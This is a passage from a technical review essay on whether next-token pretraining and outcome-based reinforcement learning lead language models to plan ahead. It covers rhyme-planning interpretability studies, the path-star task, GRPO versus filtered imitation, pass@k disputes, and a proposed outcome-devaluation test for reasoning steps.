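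However, this result is about ideal functions and does not establish what a real network learns. Calculating V exactly means summing over all continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations that are ten tokens long. A network has to approximate that sum from the text so far. Blondel and colleagues list this difficulty among the limitations of their work, along with the errors that remain after real training. They cite a proof that some transformer can approximate the ideal scores as closely as one likes, but its width has to grow with the vocabulary. Their own experiments used tiny models on synthetic data.

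The word "value" can also mislead, because having a value for the future does not require looking ahead. If AC makes up 72 per cent of the responses in ordinary text, AD 8 per cent, BC 8 per cent and BD 12 per cent, and the score of each complete response is the logarithm of its frequency, the same recursion gives a value after A of log(0.72 + 0.08) = log 0.80. This is the logarithm of how often responses begin with A, which a learner could find by counting first tokens, without considering any continuation. In this formal sense every accurate next-token predictor, even a table of counts, contains a value for the future. Only an examination of a network can show whether it computes that value by looking ahead.

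### Plans found inside language models

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of rhyme by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes in detail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the newline. In a test on 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

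The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. The line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit when "rabbit" was active, but called it a powerful habit when "rabbit" was suppressed. The model was therefore doing more than storing a rhyme until the end of the line.

However, Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on more than predicting existing text, so its planning could come from any stage of training. Open models are more informative here because their developers often also release a base version that has only been pretrained.

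In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of each, except for one model with no public base version. They averaged the hidden states at the end of first lines for each of two rhyme sounds, then added the difference between the averages at a single position while the model wrote. Without this steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering it towards "-ight" changed the line from the third word onwards, to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

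Maar and colleagues then tested whether the unaltered lines prepare for their rhymes. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, although the prompt didn't indicate that the line came from a poem. Since this included the base models, some preparation for a rhyme can arise without any reward on a model's own output, though instruction-tuned versions rhymed better than base versions.

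Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word, and that representation causes it to write both the word and a context in which the word fits. Reading a later word off the hidden states is not enough to meet this standard. In a story-writing test, a trained readout predicted fairly well, for some models, which animal the next sentence would introduce. But when Hanna and Ameisen swapped in the hidden states from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in under 10 per cent of cases.

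In their clearest positive result, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often wrote "a" by mistake, amplifying the "accountant" features made "an" more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze the features in between, so a direct link between "accountant" and "an" in the output layer does not fully explain it.

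Across a whole line of verse, the same models planned much less. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases in the larger models, but the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words had. The models usually detected near the end of the second line that a rhyme was due, and attended back to the first line to find the sound. A few circuits prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

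These experiments mostly used instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning may include reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen tested the base versions on the two-word tasks but did not examine those models' internal computations. The base models did slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the instruction-tuned models did much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in small arithmetic problems. Hanna and Ameisen attributed the difference to the kinds of text used in each stage of training.

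Jacopin looked for the Anthropic result in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. Interventions on rhyme features worked only right next to where the model writes the rhyme. Injecting a word at the newline made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing all the network's states at the newline with those from a poem that rhymed differently changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin sees this as a limit on the original result's scope rather than a refutation, partly because the study had to find its features by a different method.

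| Source | Models | Training before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, as described by Jacopin | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Pretraining and further training as an assistant | Rhyme word active at the newline, and changing it changes the line |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Pretraining only, and instruction-tuned | Lines prepare for their rhymes more than chance would predict |
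| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned; base versions tested on behaviour only | Planning for the next word but one; little across a line |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Pretraining only | No plan found at the newline |

The results on small models conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues obtained their consistent effects by steering the last word of the first line. If a small model stores the rhyme sound at that word and retrieves it only near the end of the second line, as in the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen describe, then altering the newline would have no effect. The stored sound would be a breadcrumb, and any planning in a demanding sense would cover only a very short span.

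Looking ahead seems to depend on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that simple readouts at the newline can predict the coming rhyme, and that this ability emerges in the larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The first line already fixes the sound of the rhyme, so the readouts may partly be detecting information carried over from that line. Still, the trend agrees with what Hanna and Ameisen found by intervention, and it suggests that failures in models with a billion parameters are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

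### Where teacher forcing fails to teach a plan

The usual counterexample is a task on which next-token training fails completely. Bachmann and Nagarajan built it from star-shaped graphs, in which several separate paths lead away from a central start node. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one path. It must then write out the path from start to goal, node by node.

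The only decision is which node comes first after the start. From there, each node has a single connection leading outwards, which determines the next node. The first node is easy to find by tracing the path back from the goal, because only one path leads back, but writing that node down first requires completing the whole trace beforehand.

Because teacher forcing supplies the true earlier nodes, the model soon learns to look up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. After that, predicting the later nodes no longer trains the model to find the goal. Only predicting the first node could, and learning from that alone is very hard. If the backward trace takes several operations and any single mistake ruins the answer, a partly correct procedure does not reduce the loss, so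 the model would have to find the entire procedure at once.

Small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and a non-transformer design called Mamba all fitted their 200,000 training examples but failed on new graphs of the same shape. Their accuracy was about one divided by the number of paths, which is what choosing the first node at random would give. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end. Training on the path written backwards, from goal to start, solved the problem.

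Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the true earlier nodes in the input with dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. This removed the cheat and worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examines the failure and also notes that the remedy works inconsistently.

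Blondel and colleagues answer that training failed to reach the minimum of the next-token loss, and that a model at that minimum would trace the path correctly. This is correct and compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's point, which is about what training finds. The networks learned something else, even though the task has a simple solution and the loss penalised every wrong first node.

The failure on the star graphs is good evidence that next-token training can miss a plan, but not that reinforcement learning with an outcome reward would find it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, because it supplies the right "an" even when the model fails to prepare for "accountant", and that models may face more pressure when their poor planning has consequences. On the star graphs, however, the likelihood loss already identifies the correct first node in every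 example. A reward for reaching the goal would only indicate whether the model's own guess was right, so the model would still have to discover the backward trace, but from a weaker signal.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) concludes that models can learn to look ahead when the task demands it. It examined models trained on path-finding tasks and found that they contained information about tokens beyond the next one, whether they had learned to predict one token at a time or several.

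### Predicting further ahead without a reward

Much of the work since then has kept likelihood training but changed what the model predicts. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several future tokens from one position. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that large models such as DeepSeek's are trained with it. In an invited talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan reports that next-token learning fails and multi-token methods do well on small tasks that require planning far ahead with an element of chance.

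*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* argues that predicting a few more tokens captures mostly short-range connections. Its method also trains models to predict a summary of the text further ahead, such as which words will appear in it. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters pretrained this way did better at mathematics, reasoning and coding than models pretrained with next-token or multi-token prediction.

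*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) has the model look ahead before it writes. At chosen points, the model feeds its hidden states back into its context for several steps instead of choosing a token. Training compares these hidden steps with the tokens that actually come next. Each hidden step can attend to all the others, so the model's prediction of the fifth token can change its prediction of the first. The model writes a visible token only after these steps.

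| Task | Ordinary next-token training | Extra "pause" tokens | Hidden look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (logical reasoning) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The pause tokens give the model extra positions to compute in without requiring it to predict the future there, and they help much less. These results count against the claim that ordinary next-token training already produces as much foresight as it could. They count equally against the idea that foresight requires a reward, because every model in the comparison learned from fixed text.

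### Forecasting a consequence and choosing by it

In Sudoku, the training text is always a correct solution, so the most probable next digit is also the one that leads to success, and a model that looks ahead to predict the text would write the same digits as one that looks ahead to solve the puzzle. Prediction and success also coincide for the article in "an accountant" and the rhymes in a good couplet, because competent writers choose both with the later word in mind. In such cases a network trained by likelihood may well represent a later word and pick the current one to suit it. This comes close to the third claim, that the network represents the outcome and uses it to choose.

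The two kinds of model differ where the writers of the text chose badly, as in the A/B example. In its two-token version, an ideal predictor of the reference text writes B with probability 0.2, while the best policy under the reward writes it with probability 0.46, although both use the same forecasts of what follows A and B.

A model trained on the games of weak chess players may predict a blunder by working out which trap the player has overlooked. An outcome reward would push it towards the sound move instead, and the look-ahead it learned in pretraining might be most of what it needs to find that move.

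## The case that outcome reinforcement is filtered imitation

A critic can also argue from the training rule itself. In filtered imitation, or rejection fine-tuning, a developer samples many answers from a model, discards the wrong ones and applies likelihood training to the rest. This seems unlikely to produce foresight, since each update only makes the model more likely to repeat a text that already exists. Policy-gradient training with an outcome reward of 1 or 0 makes the same updates, so the critic concludes that it adds no special foresight either.

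### The same loss on selected text

For a single episode with outcome reward R, the policy gradient lowers the loss

−R Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

When the reward R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing and each right answer contributes its likelihood loss. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. With these rewards and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy-gradient loss on a batch of samples equals the likelihood loss on the correct ones. This also requires that no baseline be subtracted from the reward, because a baseline would give wrong answers negative credit.

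Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the corresponding result for averages over many episodes:

∇J = P(success) × E[ ∇ log π(answer) | success ]

Likelihood training on the model's own successes moves the parameters along the expectation on the right. If the samples come from the current model, this is the same direction as outcome reinforcement, and the two methods differ only in step size.

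The A/B example, in which success follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.6, confirms this. The model writes B 20 per cent of the time, but B makes up 60 per cent of the successes, so likelihood training on the successes pushes B's logit up by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Multiplying by the success rate of 0.2 gives 0.08, the same push as the policy gradient.

Now suppose the developer fits the model completely to its successes, samples again from the new model, and repeats:

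| Round | Probability of B before | Share of episodes: A, then success | Share of episodes: B, then success | Probability of B after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Each round multiplies the odds of B by six, the ratio of the two success rates. If the developer also kept the failures, the model would relearn its existing behavior, and B would stay at 0.20.

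The critic is right that the per-token rule doesn't refer to the outcome. After the first round, the model writes B with probability 0.6, which is the probability that a successful episode began with B. A network can learn this without a new kind of computation, just as it could learn the opening moves of good chess players by predicting what comes next in a collection of successful games.

But the filter selects episodes by their outcomes, which the model's own first token helped cause. Filtered imitation is therefore not consequence-blind in janus's sense, even though every update has the form of imitation. The equivalence makes policy gradients look more like imitation, but it also means that filtered imitation selects steps for their effects.

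Fresh samples also matter. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on paths through a random network of 100 nodes, then tested it on finding paths between new pairs of nodes. Further training on the same fixed paths steadily lowered its accuracy on new pairs, while policy-gradient training raised it. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to exploration, because the model, as it improves, finds correct paths that were not in the original data.

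In the same experiment, policy gradient training without a penalty for diverging from the original model reached 100 per cent accuracy in training, but the model ended up producing only one path for each pair. Training beyond that point lowered accuracy on new pairs. The model lost the other paths because a reward of 1 for any valid path does nothing to keep several in use, and chance differences between them build up.

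### One choice or many

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *RL in Name Only?*, arguing that the usual problem setup leaves little for reinforcement learning to do. In that setup, each token changes the state in a completely predictable way, and every token of the response receives the same credit. On this view, writing a response is a single choice among a huge number of possible responses, and the tokens spell out that choice. A problem with one situation, one choice and one reward is called a contextual bandit.

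This description is accurate, but treating the response as one choice gives exactly the same gradient as treating each token as a separate choice, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Averaged over many responses, that gradient still raises the probability of the tokens that improve the outcome, as in the A/B example.

Samineni and colleagues then analyse Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to one prompt and credits each by how its reward compares with the group's. With right-or-wrong rewards, its objective splits into two parts, one raising the likelihood of correct answers and the other lowering the likelihood of wrong ones. They compared GRPO with simpler procedures that give every answer of the same kind equal weight. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,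 and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The accuracies for two sizes of Qwen2.5, in per cent, were:

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| Imitating successes | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Suppressing failures | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
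| Both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Samineni and colleagues base their claim of equivalence on the procedure that makes correct answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. It comes closest to GRPO overall, and with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models it again came within about a point of GRPO on GSM8K. But making a wrong answer less likely is not imitation in any ordinary sense. The procedure is a policy gradient with credits of +1 and −1, so the result mainly indicates that GRPO's particular weights do not matter much.

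The row for imitating successes is a better test of the critic's claim, and its results are mixed. Imitating successes scored 6 points higher than GRPO on Countdown with the smaller model and 18 points lower with the larger one. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods scored about the same, at 56.92 and 55.96 per cent.

GSM8K may be too easy to separate the methods. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for mathematics, scored 0.07 per cent before this training and over 80 per cent after it, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning to give answers in the expected format. Suppressing failures alone produced most of the gain on GSM8K but no gain on Countdown.

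Samineni and colleagues also dispute the common view that longer answers after reinforcement learning are in themselves evidence that a model has learned to think further ahead. The version of GRPO they study divides an answer's credit by its length. If a wrong answer has a credit of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and only −0.001 when it has 1,000, so a model can reduce the penalty on each token by writing more. A right answer gets more credit per token if it is short. On Countdown, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO, after an initial fall, and also under the procedure that used both right and wrong answers. They did not grow when the model imitated only right answers.

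However, the bias depends on dividing by each answer's length, which uniform credit does not require. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used a version of GRPO that normalises over tokens instead, and the models still wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning than before it. The length bias is real, but it probably doesn't fully explain why the answers get longer.

### What failed answers contribute

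Real training uses small groups of samples, and there the treatment of failures can separate two methods that agree on average. Abdulsalam and colleagues work this out for GRPO. Suppose a group has G answers, of which n succeed, and some feature, such as a particular kind of step, occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Ignoring some details of the algorithm, GRPO makes the feature more common or less common according to the sign of

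k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, and the same invalid step appears in one of the right answers and both of the wrong ones. The share of right answers containing the step minus the share of wrong answers containing it is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Filtered imitation keeps only the right answers and trains the model to reproduce them in full, including the invalid step.

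If these proportions held over unlimited samples, filtered imitation would also make the step less common, because the step would occur in three quarters of all answers but only half of the successful ones. With few samples, the model instead copies whatever features the successful answers happened to have.

The strongest test of the equivalence so far is by Abdulsalam and colleagues, who used an artificial language of 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into one or more short strings, and each string contracts back to exactly one symbol. They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains in which each step was one expansion or contraction. The model then had to reduce a long string to the single symbol that had generated it, writing out every step within 256 tokens. It received a reward of 1 if the steps had the right format and ended in the right symbol, even if some steps broke the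 rules.

The easiest problems have a step-by-step solution that fits within the limit. At each higher level the plain solution needs one more step, so it no longer fits and the model has to find something shorter. Since the researchers know all the rules, they can sort every shortcut the model writes:

- A macro contraction combines successive steps. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model may go straight from "bae" to "a".
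- A parallel contraction carries out two independent steps at once.
- A spurious contraction does not follow from the rules at all, though the answer may still come out right.

GRPO and filtered imitation used the same prompts, the same reward, and the same number of samples per prompt from the current model. Filtered imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems.

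Filtered imitation failed even though it explored enough to produce plenty of shortcuts, because a large share of them were spurious throughout training. GRPO kept spurious shortcuts rare. Its macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most macro contractions reused shortcuts that the model had found earlier.

This is good evidence that imitating successes differs in practice from running GRPO, even when both use fresh samples. It does not refute Samineni and colleagues' broader version, which also suppresses failures, because the experiment did not test imitation with that addition.

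Chaudhry made a similar comparison with a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on counting problems with whole-number answers. All the samples for filtered imitation were drawn once, from the base model. Chaudhry tuned filtered imitation over 27 runs and left GRPO's settings alone, but GRPO still scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on test problems. On one set of prompts, GRPO scored 77.8 per cent, filtered imitation 66.9 and the base model 67.3. Three rounds of resampling raised filtered imitation's score by 3.2 points, closing about 30 per cent of the gap.

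The rest of the gap has several possible causes. GRPO learned from failures, but it also resampled 300 times, compared with three for filtered imitation, and used a higher learning rate. The samples that filtered imitation kept came mostly from easy prompts, which produce the most successes. In the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 came from hard prompts. Chaudhry therefore limits the conclusion to this recipe and budget, and notes that the studies in which filtered methods matched GRPO resampled at every iteration.

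### Whether reinforcement only reweights the base model

If training can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, the trained model may not be able to do anything that the base model could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

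Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning easier to sample but does not create it, while likelihood training on a stronger model's output can add new reasoning patterns.

ProRL reached the opposite conclusion, that enough training makes a model able to solve some problems the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Long runs are hard to keep stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which extending the training caused a sharp drop in programming scores that lasted until the developers reset the reference model and the optimizer.

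The dispute has since narrowed. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine public models and found that only one narrowly passed a statistical test for being ahead of its base model at few attempts and behind it at many, and that none passed after correction for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length also distorted the results, because base models reach them more often.

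On 1,060 new competition problems with a generous limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them ProRL's, scored about 2 points below their base model at 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss.

Yang traced the losses to a small minority of problems, 33 of the 1,060 for each of the smaller models. On these, the trained model never gave the right answer in 128 attempts, and a single repeated wrong answer made up more than half of its responses. The base model had solved two problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. A general tendency to sharpen whatever the base model could already do would not produce such different results on the two.

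In controlled runs with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 problems, four GRPO models had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than their base model by the end, though the evidence that the base model overtook them was statistically secure for only one. A model fine-tuned on reference solutions solved 24 more than the base model. Those solutions came from outside the model, so the result supports the contrast Yue and colleagues draw between outcome reinforcement and learning from a stronger source, but it is not evidence that filtered imitation works better than GRPO.

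Other studies give evidence on both sides. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points on single attempts but fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent at 64 attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model could not solve became solvable. It attributes the fall in pass@256 to further training on problems the model already solves. Restricting updates to the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's.

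Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the solution about 60 per cent of the time. Training has only made steps the base model could already take more likely, but the model now regularly writes a full solution that the base model almost never wrote. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that improving the solvable parts lets a model build reasoning paths that were absent before.

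The results from the artificial language fit this account. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems. It solved none at the two hardest levels, where GRPO later found solutions within 16 attempts. The pretraining text still mattered a great deal. When it contained few runs of consecutive contractions, GRPO never reliably developed shortcuts, even if contractions were just as common overall.

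Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits (networks of logical operations such as "and" and "or"). They disguised the operations as meaningless tokens, taught the model to remove one gate at a time, and then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. At four levels where removing one gate at a time no longer fitted within the limit, GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts.

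All of those successes used a valid shortcut. The model also used one shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits that allowed it. It never used another shortcut with a different logical structure, although 11 circuits allowed it.

How far models can go in combining skills remains unsettled. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could build expressions with shapes not seen in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains of calculations, but it brought no improvement unless earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but models usually failed on problems that required two of them together.

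"Reweighting" can also refer to two different changes. Sharpening makes whatever the model already favours more likely, while selection by outcome makes whatever earns reward more likely. In the A/B example, sharpening would make A almost certain, whereas selection by outcome moves the model to B. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found that sharpening the base model did not reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning.

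The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected about 4 per cent of positions and raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced about a third of the gain by itself. When they kept that opening but used the base model's most likely token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent.

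The borrowed tokens also changed the text around them. The average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, although the base model still wrote 96 per cent of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that one early choice can change everything that follows.

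## Whether being selected for an outcome means computing with that outcome in view

Policy gradients and filtered imitation both make a step more common because of what followed it. The case for forward-looking computation also requires that the network comes to compute the step for the sake of the outcome. The colour example shows that this does not necessarily follow, since a table with two entries would choose as well as a forecast.

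### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the best-known argument about this gap. It covers policy-gradient methods that learn without an explicit model of the environment. In one example, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Some of these look ahead, such as the thought that it will be fun to see friends. Others are closer to reflexes, such as taking a bite when a slice is near the mouth.

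In another example, someone presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. This strengthens rules like "grab the object when the trash detector responds to something in the middle of the view". The AI's computation need not refer to the button. Turner points out that if the room happened to have blue walls, nobody would expect the AI to start working towards blue walls.

Turner concludes that trained agents will not mainly value their reward signal, which is a separate question from whether they look ahead. An AI that foresees a trash bag tearing and lifts it from below is acting on a forecast, whether or not it cares about reward. Turner expects intelligent agents to steer towards futures in which the trash has been put away.

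The essay's answer to the argument from selection bears on a single step. Evolution selected organisms for how well they passed on their genes, but it did not produce organisms that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that heads for red things gets as much reward as one that heads for the goal. Likewise, a fixed rule for writing "2" after "3 +" can get as much reward as a calculation that predicts the answer.

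The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this claim because it isn't true of policy gradients in general, and he now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction matters in the A/B example because the network's computation starts out favouring A, but reward moves it towards B.

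The update can therefore strengthen a fixed rule, a forecast or some of each, depending on which parameter changes most easily raise the probability of the token. Turner suspects that networks learn most easily in terms of concepts they already have, and says that starting from a pretrained language model makes a difference that the essay does not analyse. This matters because pretrained models already represent some later words before writing them, so an outcome reward may strengthen existing forecasts.

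### Habits and goal-directed actions

Research on animal learning draws this distinction between goal-directed actions and habits, and has a test to tell them apart. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, define a goal-directed action as one chosen for the outcome it is expected to bring. A habit is a response to a cue that was present when the action earned reward, regardless of the outcome's current value. According to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, a goal-directed agent must know what its action causes in the current situation and select the action using a representation of the goal.

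Goal-directed actions and habits both become common by producing the outcome, so the history of reinforcement cannot distinguish them. To test for the difference, experimenters use outcome devaluation: they change the value of the outcome and check whether behaviour changes before any new training. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, in which rats learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats developed an aversion to the reward. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with moderate training pressed it less.

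Pressing had never made these rats ill, so they could not have learned from experience to avoid it. They had to combine their knowledge that pressing brings the reward with their new dislike of the reward. A rat that had learned only to press when it saw the lever would have kept pressing as before.

In some animal experiments, long training made actions insensitive to devaluation. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through overtraining and failed each time. Reinforcement can evidently produce both habitual actions and actions that remain sensitive to devaluation, and the amount of reinforcement is a poor predictor of which will result.

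Failing the devaluation test does not prove that an action is a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many people in earlier studies who kept working for a food after eating their fill still wanted it, perhaps for later. They used money instead of food and turned the devalued reward into a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one day. Such behaviour was much rarer than in the earlier studies, and more common in people for whom the devaluation had been less effective.

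### A devaluation test for one token

Schulz and Scheuber outline a version of the outcome-devaluation test for machines. Two identical copies of an agent learn by reward which response to give to each cue, one trained briefly and the other at length. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless and tests both copies without feedback. One can adapt this design to the first token of a chain of reasoning.

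Suppose a model solves puzzles by transforming a string over about ten written steps. A solved puzzle ends in the word "gold" or the word "silver", and either earns a reward of 1. The opening token, A or B, determines which ending the model can reach:

| Puzzle | Opening | Ending if solved | Average return in training | Average return once gold is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | Gold | 0.9 | 0 |
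| Red | B | Silver | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blue | A | Silver | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blue | B | Gold | 0.9 | 0 |

Training teaches the model to open red puzzles with A and blue ones with B. The experimenter then freezes the parameters, adds a sentence to the prompt saying that only silver counts, and measures the probabilities of A and B at the first position. These would stay roughly the same if the model opened out of habit, but if it chose based on the ending, it would switch to B on red puzzles and to A on blue ones. A general drift towards one token could not produce both changes, because they go in opposite directions.

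The sentence "only silver counts" has to be new to the model in this task. If it had appeared in training, the model could have learned a fixed response to it.

The experimenter could also devalue gold without saying so, as with the rats. Schulz and Scheuber suggest setting the reward for the outcome to zero in a separate phase. Under a plain policy gradient, however, an episode with zero reward produces no update, so the model would learn nothing from a phase in which it only received worthless gold. The phase would instead have to make the model choose between the words "gold" and "silver" and reward only "silver". The model's choices in this phase would show whether the devaluation had worked. Because the extra training could change the opening token by accident, another copy of the model should go through the same phase with two words that never end a puzzle.

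To help interpret the result, the experimenter should also ask the model which opening leads to which ending, since a model that does not know this cannot adjust its choice. Schulz and Scheuber also propose testing a "told copy", which is the model from before training with the training history described in its prompt. If the told copy switches openings too, the model could probably already choose openings by their endings before it was rewarded. Comparison with a copy trained only to imitate successful solutions would show whether reward has any effect beyond selecting successes.

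If the trained model passes, that is good evidence for the third claim at that token, that the network represents the ending and its value and uses both to choose. The network could do this by storing a direct link from A to gold, without working through the ten steps in between, just as a rat can know that the lever brings food without knowing how the machinery works.

The result may also depend on whether the model can write before it chooses. If it first writes that A leads to gold and that gold no longer counts, the computation that produces the choice can use that text instead of a forecast made inside the network. People show a partly similar effect. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, who changed the correct responses after practice. People with 4,000 practice trials gave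 the old responses more often than people with about 40, but the difference disappeared when they had more than 600 milliseconds to respond.

Changing the correct response differs from devaluing an outcome, though. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026), extra time greatly reduced errors when people had to switch responses, but it did not reduce how often they responded for a devalued outcome. A test of a reasoning step should therefore change the value of the ending, not just tell the model that the correct opening has changed.

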